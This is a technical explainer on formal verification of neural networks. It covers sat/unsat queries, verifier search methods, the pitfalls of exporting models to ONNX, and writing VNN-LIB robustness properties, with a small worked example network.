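# ONNX, VNN-LIB and the networks that formal verifiers can analyse

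## What a verifier is given and what it answers

A neural network verifier is a program that applies formal methods (the mathematical checking of software) to a trained neural network. It takes the network and a *property*, which consists of a condition that defines a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet for every input in that region. The verifier tries to prove that the property holds throughout the region, or to find an input that breaks it. Testing can find such an input but can't prove that none exists, because a region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points. Most verifiers now read the network from an ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) file, which stores it as a graph of standard operators with its weights, and the property from a text file in the VNN-LIB format.

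### The question and the possible answers

Write $f$ for the network, $P$ for the condition on its inputs and $Q$ for the condition on its outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, state the problem as deciding whether

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{R}^m:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)).$$

Both conditions are usually linear. In *local robustness*, the property that researchers check most often on image classifiers, $P$ limits each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its value in an example image, and $Q$ requires the correct class to have the highest score. Another example is ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of its networks takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and computes a score for each of five advisories ("clear of conflict", or a weak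 or strong turn to the left or right). The advisory with the lowest score is selected. One property is that the network never selects "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards the unmanned aircraft. Here $P$ is a range for each of the five inputs, and $Q$ requires some other advisory to have a lower score than "clear of conflict".

Verifiers don't attack the "for all" formula head-on. They look for a violation:

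$$\exists x:\; P(x) \wedge \neg Q(f(x)).$$

This is the *query*, the form of the property that the verifier receives, and it is true exactly when the property is false. The rewriting turns verification into the kind of question that constraint solvers already handle, which is whether a set of constraints has a solution. Any solution is a concrete input that anyone can run through the network. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) takes the names of the answers from the same solver tradition. *Sat* (satisfiable) means that a violating input, called the *counterexample*, exists and the property fails. *Unsat* means that no such input exists and the property holds. Newcomers tend to find this backwards, because someone who hopes for a safe controller is hoping for unsat. As Cordeiro and colleagues point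 out, the user also has to write the negation. For robustness, "the right class scores highest" has to become "at least one other class scores as high or higher".

A verifier may also reach neither answer. *Unknown* means that its method stopped without an answer, and *timeout* means that it ran out of time. Neither is evidence about the property. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports three different outcomes from running the verifier of the same name on ACAS Xu. The query about an intruder directly ahead was unsat on all 42 networks tested. The query about staying with an earlier "weak left" advisory was sat, and the counterexample confirmed a fault that simulations had suggested. The verifier timed out on the claim that one network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.

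A verifier is *sound* if it never claims that a property holds when it does not, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always reaches sat or unsat. A tool can have either quality without the other. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the developers' descriptions of two entrants in this yearly competition for verifiers, SuperSimple and SobolBox. SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal baseline whose method is sound but incomplete. It tries an adversarial attack (a search for counterexamples along the network's gradient), then computes bounds on the outputs, and returns unknown if the bounds are inconclusive. SobolBox samples inputs, optimises from the most promising ones, and answers unsat if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. But a range found by sampling can be narrower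 than the true range, and SobolBox's developer calls its unsat answers "high-confidence but unsound". A failed attack likewise doesn't imply that the property holds.

Complete verification is hard because of the activation function. A ReLU computes $\max(0, z)$. It is *active* when $z$ is positive and passes the value through, and *inactive* when $z$ is negative and returns 0. If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is linear, and an ordinary linear-programming solver can settle a linear query. But $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ combinations of states, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the trade-off between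 complete verifiers, whose search takes exponential time in the worst case, and incomplete ones, which solve a relaxation of the problem in polynomial time but sometimes end with no answer.

### How verifiers search

A toy network can illustrate the main methods. Let $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $|x|$. Let $P$ be $-1 \le x \le 1$ and let $Q$ be $f(x) \le 1.5$. The property holds because $|x|$ never exceeds 1 on that range, but the verifier has to prove it from the two ReLUs.

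*Bound propagation* passes ranges through the network layer by layer. Each of the two neurons lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to settle the query, because 2 is more than 1.5. It is loose because it allows both neurons to be 1 at once, which no input achieves. *Branch and bound* splits the problem into parts and bounds each one. For $x \ge 0$ the second neuron is 0 and the output is at most 1, and for $x \le 0$ the same holds with the neurons swapped. Both halves are unsat, so the whole problem is too. Tighter linear bounds make the split unnecessary here. On this range $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le (x+1)/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \le (1-x)/2$, and the two right-hand sides add up to 1, so the output is at most 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses linear bounds like these, tunes them by gradient ascent on a GPU, and splits the problem where they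 are still too loose. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, splits the input region on small networks and the states of individual neurons on larger ReLU networks.

Another family hands the query to a solver as a system of constraints. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical formula about numbers has a solution. For the toy network, it could go through the four combinations of active and inactive neurons and find that none allows an output above 1.5. Mixed-integer programming uses a 0/1 variable for each ReLU to represent whether it is active. General-purpose solvers do badly at this. Katz and colleagues gave eight simple satisfiable queries on two ACAS Xu networks to four SMT solvers and the commercial optimiser Gurobi, with a limit of four hours per query. Two of the SMT solvers solved none, the other two solved two each, and Gurobi solved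 three. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. It extends the simplex method for linear programs by letting a candidate solution temporarily violate ReLU constraints. It repairs the violations one at a time, and splits on a ReLU only when repeated repairs fail. Meanwhile it tightens the bounds on the variables. Katz and colleagues found that after Reluplex had split on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds had often fixed the state of all the others.

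Reachability methods compute the set of all outputs that the inputs in $P$ can produce and check whether it overlaps the forbidden region. In the toy network, the two neuron values always lie on one of two line segments, from (0, 0) to (1, 0) or from (0, 0) to (0, 1). An exact method carries both segments forward and gets outputs from 0 to 1. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, does this with star sets, which are polytopes stored as a centre, some directions, and linear constraints on how far to move along each. If a property fails, exact analysis can find the complete set of counterexamples, whereas other methods stop at one. The number of pieces can grow very quickly, though, so tools also enclose the true set in a simpler shape. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses zonotopes, symmetric polytopes that take little computation to carry through a linear layer. The property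 holds if the enclosure doesn't overlap the forbidden region. If it does overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only outputs that no input produces, and the tool has to refine its sets.

These families overlap a good deal. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) describes the field as borrowing from reachability analysis, optimisation and search, and many tools borrow from more than one. NeuralSAT, for instance, combines clause learning from SAT solvers with an abstraction of the network that detects infeasible cases. A user can mostly ignore which family a tool belongs to. Whether the tool is useful on a given network depends on whether it can read the file, and for years it usually could not.

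### From private files to shared ones

The ACAS Xu networks were made to replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which was inconveniently large for certified aircraft hardware; the networks need less than 3 MB. The designers divided two of the original seven inputs into steps and made one network for each combination, 45 in total. VeriVITAL's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for NNV, still uses this five-by-nine grid. The networks came as .nnet files, which are plain text. Each file contains header lines, the number and sizes of the layers, the permitted range of each input, the means and ranges for normalising the data, and then the weights and biases layer by layer. The format has no field for the activation function, so a program that reads such a file has to assume ReLU on every layer except the last, as JuliaReach's *FileFormats module* does. The format also has no way to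 specify a convolution, a sigmoid or a property to verify. Reluplex had its ten ACAS Xu properties in its source code.

In *DNNV*, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) surveyed thirteen verifiers. Two had hard-coded properties, three shared a format named RLV, and the other eight required the user to specify the property in a program that used the tool's own Python or Julia interface. Seven of the thirteen accepted ONNX networks, but each supported only some ONNX operators (22 for the ERAN tools, 15 for nnenum, and 12 each for Marabou and VeriNet), so a tool that accepted ONNX could not necessarily read a given ONNX network.

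Because of this, anyone who wanted to compare tools had to translate the benchmarks. Researchers converted ACAS Xu to RLV for one pair of verifiers and to ONNX, with the properties again hard-coded, for another. Each conversion could also change the problem by accident, so that the tools were no longer solving the same one. Other benchmarks were used only with their original verifier. Shriver and colleagues single out Neurify's DAVE benchmark, which no other verifier had used because of its format. They developed DNNV, a program that simplifies the network, rewrites the property and translates both for the chosen tool. It raised the verifiers' support for existing benchmarks from 30% to 74%, which indicates how much of the incompatibility was unrelated to the verification algorithms.

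The lasting remedy came from the competition, VNN-COMP. According to its website, it grew out of a 2019 workshop and first took place in 2020. The first edition was a friendly competition with eight teams and no winner. Teams ran their tools on their own machines, which had from 4 to 40 CPUs and from 16 to 756 GB of memory, so Brix and colleagues consider the reported results incomparable. In 2021 the organisers ran every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost, and they fixed ONNX as the format for networks and VNN-LIB as the format for properties. ACAS Xu was converted to the new formats as 186 *instances*, each made up of one network, one query and a time limit of 116 seconds. The original runs had taken from seconds to days. The benchmark was still in use in 2026, with the same 186 instances.

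Under the 2021 rules, a tool could answer sat without showing a counterexample, so when tools contradicted each other, the organisers could not tell which was right. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes two stopgap rules that were considered, a majority vote and "odd-one-out". The second counted an answer as wrong only if one tool disagreed with all the others. The choice of rule could affect whether ERAN or OVAL came third, and Bak, Liu and Johnson conceded that under either rule, a tool that disagreed with all the others might have been correct. In 2022 the competition therefore added a file format for counterexamples, similar to VNN-LIB. Under the rule given in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022), a tool that answers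 sat in a dispute must produce a valid counterexample, or its answer counts as wrong. The rule requires proof of the sat answer because a single input, run through the network, is enough to prove it, while an unsat answer has no comparably short proof.

VNN-LIB borrows its syntax from SMT-LIB, the common language of SMT solvers. An SMT-LIB query contains the whole problem, including every variable and constraint, each with a fixed meaning. A VNN-LIB query, by contrast, constrains some input and output variables but does not define the network that connects them. The network is in a separate ONNX file, which the user passes to the verifier alongside the query.

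The query could also have included the weights, and Katz and colleagues did something similar when they encoded ACAS Xu networks for general SMT solvers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard keeps the network and query separate so that the verifier can work directly on the file that will run in deployment, rather than on a re-encoded copy that nobody executes. Separate files also avoid storing the network repeatedly. SOCRATES, a rival format of the time, put the network and property into a single JSON file, and Shriver and colleagues objected that this duplicates the network for each property. With separate files, the 186 ACAS Xu instances need only 45 networks and 10 property files.

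The drawback is that a VNN-LIB file has no complete meaning of its own, because it depends on ONNX, which has no formal semantics and keeps changing. The argument from deployment also depends on the ONNX file being what actually runs. Many networks are first built in a training framework and then translated to ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues write $f$ for the network before translation and $f^*$ for the network after it, and the verifier's answer is about $f^*$.

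## Exporting a trained network to ONNX

Export, the step from $f$ to $f^*$, usually takes a single function call. The call can succeed but write a file that computes a different function from $f$ or that no verifier can read. Most of these failures come from differences between what a training framework allows and what an ONNX file can hold.

### Inside the file

An ONNX file consists of a graph and some metadata. The graph is a list of *nodes*, each of which applies one operator, such as `MatMul` (matrix multiplication) or `Relu`, to named values and names the results. Two nodes are connected if one uses the name of the other's result as an input, so the file has no separate list of edges. The ONNX specification requires that each computed value have a unique name, that the graph contain no cycles, and that every node come after the nodes whose results it uses. A program can therefore evaluate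 the network by going through the list once, and a verifier can propagate bounds in the same order.

The trained weights are *initializers*, which are named tensors (arrays with any number of dimensions) stored in the file. Settings such as the stride of a convolution are *attributes* of the node. The graph also declares its inputs and outputs, each with a name, an element type (a number format such as float32 or int8) and a shape. The shape must give the number of dimensions, but the size of each dimension can be a number, a variable such as `N`, or missing. Shapes are optional for the values between input and output, so a tool that needs those shapes may have to infer them.

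An initializer may also have the same name as one of the graph's inputs, in which case it is only a default that whoever runs the model may override. This is awkward for verification, because a property that holds "for every input" could then be read as covering the weights too. PyTorch's exporter turns weights into inputs only if the user asks for it, according to its manual, *torch.export-based ONNX Exporter* (2025).

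The metadata includes the *opset*, the version number of the operator definitions. ONNX's *API Reference* shows opset 28 with version 1.23.0 of the software. The opset number goes up whenever the project adds, removes or modifies an operator. A common modification turns an attribute into an input, as happened in opset 13 to `Unsqueeze`, which inserts a dimension of size 1. A program written for the older definition won't find the attribute. Published definitions stay fixed, so the opset number determines which version of each operator a file uses. The specification requires an implementation to support every operator in the opsets that a file imports, or reject the file. Each verifier supports only a small part of the default opset, so on a literal reading it would have to reject practically every file. In practice, verifiers read the file and stop at the first node they can't handle.

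### A small network as a graph

Take a classifier with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 + x_1), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1), \quad y_0 = h_1 + h_2, \quad y_1 = h_1 - h_2 + 0.5.$$

The larger output determines the class. If the input is a row vector $X$ of shape [1, 2], the stored tensors are

$$W_1 = W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

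The first column of $W_1$ produces $x_0 + x_1$ and the second produces $x_0 - x_1$. The graph needs only four nodes, and the last column of the table shows each node's output for the input (1.0, 0.5).

| Node | Operator | Reads | Produces | Value for (1.0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `MatMul` | X, W1 | Z | (1.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | `Relu` | Z | H | (1.5, 0.5) |
| 3 | `MatMul` | H, W2 | S | (2.0, 1.0) |
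| 4 | `Add` | S, B | Y | (2.0, 1.5) |

The outputs are 2.0 and 1.5, so the network puts this input in class 0. Other graphs compute the same function. For example, an exporter could merge nodes 3 and 4 into a `Gemm`, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a bias in one step. Someone who only wants to run the network wouldn't notice the change, but a verifier that doesn't support `Gemm` can read only the original graph.

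### Choices at export

The first step in exporting a network is to put it in inference mode. During training, dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero, and batch normalisation rescales activations by the statistics of the current batch. In inference mode, dropout does nothing, and batch normalisation uses stored statistics, which makes it a linear operation. PyTorch 2.6 deprecated the exporter argument that set the mode, so users now have to set it on the model before export. If they forget, the file may contain a random operator, in which case it does not define a single function $f^*$ whose properties can be verified.

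The natural batch size is 1, because verification concerns one input at a time. According to PyTorch's *torch.onnx* (2025), the exporter fixes each dimension at its size in the user's example inputs unless the user names it in `dynamic_shapes`. The example in the exporter's manual has batches of 97 rows with 8 numbers each. With fixed sizes, this input tensor has 776 variables, and a property about one row would also have to account for the other 96. A free batch size avoids this, but the verifier must then choose a size, and the exporter can record conditions on it. The manual gives the example of a condition that the size must be at least 2, which would exclude the batch size of 1 that verification needs.

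Preprocessing can go inside the graph or stay outside. Suppose the small network expects raw measurements divided by 10. If the division stays outside, a tolerance of ±1 in the measurements has to become ±0.1 in the property, and forgetting this makes the property ten times too strong. If the division goes inside, the property can use the original units, but the graph needs one more node. A simple scaling can avoid the extra node, because dividing $W_1$ by 10 has the same effect. The old .nnet files had header fields for the normalisation constants. ONNX has only free-form metadata, so anyone who keeps the normalisation outside has to pass the constants on separately. CAISAR, a platform that translates one specification for several verifiers, handles ACAS Xu this way. Its release notes, in OCaml's *caisar* (2024), list explicit normalisation and denormalisation functions in the ACAS Xu example.

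The element type should match the one used in deployment, because changing the precision can alter the outputs much more than a correct export does. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) exported a recurrent network that estimates an aircraft's weight and compared its outputs with the original's on 4,288 samples. The largest difference was $7 \times 10^{-7}$ with 32-bit floats, $3 \times 10^{-3}$ with 16-bit floats, and $2 \times 10^{-2}$ with bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits. Using 64-bit floats barely reduced the difference (to $6 \times 10^{-7}$), presumably because the original computes in 32 bits.

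The opset version should be one that the verifier supports, as PyTorch's documentation advises for any program that receives the exported file. If the user leaves `opset_version` unset, PyTorch uses its own recommended version. Verifiers can require a much older one. In June 2024, CAISAR's developers said they supported opset 13. A file with a newer opset might still work if none of its operators have changed since the supported version, but this isn't guaranteed.

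By default, `torch.onnx.export` saves the weights in a separate data file, so a verifier that receives only the .onnx file has a graph without weights. The separate file is unavoidable above ONNX's limit of 2 GB, but for a small network it is simpler to switch this setting off.

### What the exporter can lose

Since version 2.9, PyTorch's exporter has used an engine called torch.export by default. The engine traces the model on the example inputs and produces a graph that contains only tensor operations, expressed in a standard set of PyTorch operators. With some exceptions, this removes Python's loops, branches and data structures, and the engine records the conditions on tensor shapes under which the removal is valid. The exporter then translates the operators into ONNX nodes and, by default, simplifies the result by precomputing constants and deleting redundant parts. Version 2.11 removed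 the option to retry a failed capture with the older TorchScript exporter.

Tracing has a well-known failure. Suppose that someone writes the ReLU of the small network as a Python branch that keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with 0. With (1.0, 0.5) as the example input, both hidden sums are positive. A tracer that records only the operations it observes finds no ReLU at all, and the exported network computes

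$$y_0 = 2x_0, \qquad y_1 = 2x_1 + 0.5.$$

For (1.0, 0.5) this gives the correct outputs, 2.0 and 1.5. For (0, 1) it gives 0 and 2.5, where the original gives 1.0 and 1.5. Both networks choose class 0 exactly when $x_0 - x_1 > 0.25$, so they assign the same class to every input, and comparing their accuracy would not reveal the error. However, $y_0 \ge 0$ holds for every input to the original network but not for every input to the exported one.

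PyTorch's remedy is `torch.cond`, which puts both branches into the graph. The verifier then has to support conditional nodes, so it is better to rewrite the branch as an ordinary ReLU where possible. The exporter also hard-codes the values of arguments that aren't tensors. If a model takes its temperature as a Python number and the user exports the model with the value 1.0, the file describes the network only at temperature 1.0.

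Shapes that depend on the input cause two problems. If the batch size is left free, a line of code that flattens an image can be exported as several nodes that read the size, compute the new shape and pass it to `Reshape`. Fixing the sizes usually removes these nodes, because the exporter can then compute the shape in advance. A detector that returns one row for each object it finds is harder to handle, because the number of outputs depends on the pixel values, while a property about $f(x)$ assumes a fixed number. One solution is to export the network only up to the last layer with a fixed-size output and state the property on that output.

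*Custom operators* are those outside the standard set. ONNX lets anyone define new operators, but a file that uses one may contain only its name, and a program that doesn't support the operator can't evaluate the node. PyTorch users can supply a translation into standard operators through `custom_translation_table`. ONNX also allows *functions*, which are operators defined by a small graph inside the file that a program can substitute for the node. A special layer is often a combination of ordinary ones. Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, trained traffic-sign classifiers with Larq, a library in which one function performs both the convolution and the binarisation that reduces each number to +1 or −1. The competition's description of their benchmark lists convolution and sign as separate operators.

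Exporting even a simple network can add nodes that its designer never wrote, typically ones that reshape a tensor, reorder its dimensions or convert its element type. A tool that doesn't support one of these nodes can't process the network, even though the node may do nothing of mathematical interest. Valot and colleagues exported two Keras models for programs that generate C code from ONNX files. They report that they always had to adapt the exported graph to the operators and parameters that the code generator supported, even for a plain ReLU network with three fully connected layers. The other model was a recurrent network, and none of the generators supported its `LSTM` operator, so they rebuilt it by hand in Scade, a design tool for safety-critical software. Users of verifiers also have to adapt exported graphs. PyTorch makes this a little easier by attaching metadata to each node, including,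 where available, the line of source code that produced it.

### Comparing the file with the original

ONNX's `check_model` function tests whether a file is well formed, but it does not run automatically when a file is loaded. According to ONNX's security notes, a file can pass the check and still contain nodes that break the specification. A well-formed file can also compute the wrong function, as the small network without its ReLUs does.

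The more useful test is to run both versions on the same inputs. With `verify=True`, PyTorch's exporter checks the exported model in ONNX Runtime, the most common program for running ONNX files. The method `call_reference` runs the model with a reference implementation instead. If the outputs differ, `compute_values` returns intermediate values by name, so the user can look for the first node where the versions diverge. The comparison should use raw scores rather than classes, and inputs other than the example used for the export. Spreading the inputs over the region that the property covers, including its corners, also helps, because the verifier's result applies to the whole region and a test set may contain few points from it.

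How close do the outputs need to be? Valot and colleagues derive the tolerance from the requirements on the model. Write $g$ for the true quantity that the network estimates. Then

$$|g - f^*| \le |g - f| + |f - f^*|,$$

so the exported model may deviate from the original by whatever error the original has left unused. For the aircraft-weight network, the designers accepted a maximum error of 1.0 and the original reached 0.55, which leaves about 0.44. Valot and colleagues repeat the calculation for seven other measures of accuracy, of which the strictest leaves 0.008. The difference measured with 32-bit floats is more than 10,000 times smaller than that.

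The same reasoning applies to a verified property. If each output of $f$ stays within $\delta$ of the same output of $f^*$ throughout the region, then a proof that the correct class leads by more than $2\delta$ in $f^*$ also proves that it leads in $f$. Sampling can't establish such a $\delta$, because it gives only the largest difference found so far, and Valot and colleagues leave a sound bound to future research.

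### What the file leaves undefined

An ONNX file doesn't fully determine a function, because the definitions of the operators are mostly informal. In 2024, Cordeiro and colleagues found that the convolution operator was described in a single sentence, which said roughly that it takes an input and a filter and computes the output. For details of some other operators, the documentation refers readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow. Verifier developers therefore have to work out the exact behaviour from somebody else's implementation, and they can reach different conclusions about unusual settings.

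Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail for specifying a model. The lowest is ordinary mathematics over real numbers. The second adds number formats and what happens when a result doesn't fit, such as when a program adds 1 to an 8-bit integer that holds 127. The third fixes the order of all elementary operations and the approximations used for functions such as the exponential. The highest adds hardware details, including which values sit in registers and whether a multiplication and an addition share one rounding step. Valot and colleagues place ONNX at the lowest level, "more or less", because some operator definitions lack critical details. ONNX records number formats but not what happens on overflow, so it does not reach the second level.

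The order of operations matters because floating-point addition is not associative. In 32-bit floats, $(10^8 - 10^8) + 0.5$ is 0.5, but $10^8 + (-10^8 + 0.5)$ is 0, because numbers near $10^8$ are 8 apart and the 0.5 is rounded away. A `MatMul` node specifies which products to add, but not their order. Rounding can also break properties that a function has in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the activation function $x / (|x| + 1)$, which never decreases as $x$ grows. In 32-bit floats, it is 0.9375 at 15 but slightly less at 15.00000286.

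This gap exists because the ONNX specification deliberately leaves implementers free to interpret the graph, compile it or build it into hardware. A format that fixed every rounding step would rule out most of the ways to make networks fast. ONNX Runtime, for example, can fuse neighbouring layers, and it doesn't guarantee the same convolution algorithm from one run to the next. The specification also expects the same model to give the same output on the same input, but this is true only up to small numerical differences. Most users can accept these differences, but they are a concern for someone who wants to rely on a proof about $f^*$ in an aircraft.

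People who certify aircraft software are therefore prominent among those trying to close the gap. In 2024 they and others formed the ONNX Safety-Related Profile working group, now called SONNX, to define a subset of ONNX precisely. Its members include Airbus, Thales, ONERA, CEA and the University of Minho. According to the abstract of a 2026 workshop talk in DATE's *SONNX*, the group aims to meet industrial and safety requirements without diverging from the standard. Critical Software's *Dependable AI*, a news item from one of the member companies, describes two papers from the group accepted at conferences in 2026. One defines operators both mathematically and as an implementation, and proves that the implementation matches the mathematics. The other does the same for whole graphs, with a mathematical definition that is non-deterministic (presumably because independent nodes can run in any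 order) and an implementation that is provably deterministic. The group intends the result as a verified reference for testing faster implementations.

A precise profile would help verifier developers a good deal, since they could check their interpretation of `Conv` against it instead of against another program's source code. The profile has not been released, and Roy and colleagues note that as of 2026 the group had not announced a release date. It would also be useful only for networks that stay within the subset of ONNX it defines.

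### Other ways to store the network

The trouble comes partly from the format itself, so one could choose another. The closest alternative is NNEF, the Khronos Group's Neural Network Exchange Format. Valot and colleagues mention it alongside TensorFlow Lite, StableHLO and OpenVINO, and cite earlier work that used NNEF to describe models for certification. They chose ONNX because it is more widely used in both machine learning and embedded systems. That argument is at least as strong for verification, because the shared benchmarks are already in ONNX and a better-defined format would be of little use to someone whose verifier couldn't read it.

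Keeping the network in PyTorch's own format would remove the export step and the difference between $f$ and $f^*$. Roy and colleagues point out that the theory behind VNN-LIB 2.0 allows this. But training frameworks also change from version to version, and a saved PyTorch model often contains only weights, with the computation left in Python code. Valot and colleagues considered reverse-engineering the framework to determine its exact behaviour, but rejected the idea because it would take a great deal of work and the result would be valid for only one version. Using PyTorch's format would also exclude networks from other frameworks. Postovan and Erașcu raise a similar objection to H5, the format in which Keras saves models.

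A more thorough solution is to write the network in a language that already has a formal semantics. In SMT-LIB, the first hidden neuron of the small network becomes `(ite (> (+ x0 x1) 0) (+ x0 x1) 0)`, an if-then-else over real numbers. *CAMUS* (2019) presented ONNX2SMT, a converter that handled addition, multiplication, max pooling and two-dimensional convolution but did not yet support reshaping. CAISAR added its own converter in 2023. The encoding does not make the problem easier to solve, and general SMT solvers did badly even on ACAS Xu. It also assumes exact real arithmetic, which no deployed network uses.

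*TorchLean* (2026) has a similar aim, but keeps the graph. It defines the operators in Lean, a proof assistant, so that running the network and verifying it use the same definitions. External verifiers can still do the search, and Lean then checks the certificates they return, so users don't have to trust the verifiers.

C code comes closest to what a processor executes. It fixes the number formats and the order of operations as written, and in avionics the deployed program may well be C code generated from the ONNX file. Verifying C code is done with general software verifiers. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 C programs they had written with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3% and none on about 86%. They could not reliably check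 more than one layer at a time. Some lacked the code of mathematical functions that the programs used, but supplying it did not visibly improve the results. By comparison, the best verifiers for idealised networks can handle more than a million neurons on some properties. A user who wants an answer about a network of realistic size therefore has little choice but to accept ONNX and its idealised arithmetic.

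## Writing a property in VNN-LIB 1.0

The ONNX file contains the network, and the user writes the query in VNN-LIB 1.0, a small text language. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) described the language after the competition had adopted a preliminary version. Like SMT-LIB, the language puts the operator first, so `(<= X_0 1.1)` means $X_0 \le 1.1$. Cordeiro and colleagues place it within the part of SMT-LIB called quantifier-free linear real arithmetic. Formulas in this part can add variables, multiply them by constants, and compare the results, but they can't contain "for all" or multiply two variables.

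### Variables and assertions

A competition file starts by declaring every number that enters or leaves the network. `(declare-const X_0 Real)` declares the first input and `(declare-const Y_0 Real)` the first output. The assertions follow, each containing one comparison or several joined by `and` and `or`. All assertions in a file must hold at once, so two separate assertions are equivalent to one that joins them with `and`. The verifier can choose only the X values, because the network computes the Y values from them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives rules under which the assertions define a counterexample, not the property itself.

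Many networks take a tensor with several dimensions, but the variables have only one number each. The user therefore has to flatten the tensor, normally in row-major order, in which the last index changes fastest. In a colour image of shape [1, 3, 32, 32] (one image, three channels, 32 rows, 32 columns), the value in channel $c$, row $r$ and column $s$ gets the number

$$k = 1024c + 32r + s.$$

The green value of the top-left pixel is therefore `X_1024`. Demarchi and colleagues also specify row-major order, but their formula produces column-major order because it multiplies each index by the sizes of the dimensions before it rather than after it. In a tensor with two rows and three columns, the element in row 0 and column 1 is number 1 in row-major order but number 2 by their formula. A developer who followed the formula would assign bounds to the wrong inputs.

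Published examples name variables in different ways. Demarchi and colleagues recommend one index per dimension, as in `X_0-2`, but also allow a single flattened index. They require the part before the underscore to match the tensor's name in the ONNX file. Roy and colleagues illustrate version 1.0 with `X0` and `Y0`, without underscores or declarations, and assume that any variable beginning with X is an input. The competition declares its variables and uses flattened indices, as in `X_0`. The platform CAISAR uses the same style when it writes properties for the verifier PyRAT, according to test files from Frama-C, the project that hosts CAISAR.

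Zhongkui Ma's *TorchVNNLIB* converts queries into binary files, and Ma reports that it converted all of about 1,000 queries from 23 benchmarks of VNN-COMP 2024. The published code reads everything after `X_` as a single integer, which works for `X_12` but not for `X_0-2` or `X0`. This is good evidence that the competition's files use names like `X_12`, so a file meant for many tools should use that style too. The small network from the previous section has tensors named X and Y, so its query can also satisfy the rule about matching names.

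Ma also counted the shapes of the queries. A *box* here is a region with a lower and an upper bound for each input.

| Input condition | Output condition | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| One box | All comparisons must hold | 580 |
| One box | At least one alternative must hold | 245 |
| Several boxes | All comparisons must hold | 92 |
| Several boxes | At least one alternative must hold | 34 |
| Several boxes | A separate condition for each box | 21 |
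| More complicated | More complicated | 28 |

ACAS Xu needs more than one of these shapes. The network violates the property about an intruder directly ahead if "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. This takes four comparisons that must all hold, each requiring that score to be at most the score of another advisory. Property 6 in MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* requires "clear of conflict" for a distant intruder whose angle is between $-\pi$ and $-0.7$ or between 0.7 and $\pi$. This takes two boxes, and the violation has four alternatives, one for each other advisory. A verifier can treat the eight combinations as separate problems, and the property fails if any of them is sat.

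### The robustness query for the small network

The small network puts the input (1.0, 0.5) in class 0, with outputs 2.0 and 1.5. The following query tests the network's local robustness around this input when each of the two values may change by up to $\epsilon = 0.1$.

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)

; scores of class 0 and class 1
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)

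; each input within 0.1 of the example
(assert (>= X_0 0.9))
(assert (<= X_0 1.1))
(assert (>= X_1 0.4))
(assert (<= X_1 0.6))

; violation: class 1 scores at least as high as class 0
(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
```

This network is small enough to solve by hand. The margin between the two classes is

$$y_0 - y_1 = (h_1 + h_2) - (h_1 - h_2 + 0.5) = 2h_2 - 0.5 = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1) - 0.5.$$

It is smallest where $x_0 - x_1$ is smallest, which is at the corner $(1 - \epsilon,\ 0.5 + \epsilon)$. The difference there is $0.5 - 2\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, this number is not negative, so the ReLU passes it through and the smallest margin is

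$$2(0.5 - 2\epsilon) - 0.5 = 0.5 - 4\epsilon.$$

For larger $\epsilon$ the ReLU returns 0 at the corner, and the smallest margin stays at $-0.5$.

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ the smallest margin is 0.1, so no violation exists and the query is unsat. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ the smallest margin is $-0.3$, so the query is sat, and the corner (0.8, 0.7) is a counterexample with outputs 1.6 and 1.9.

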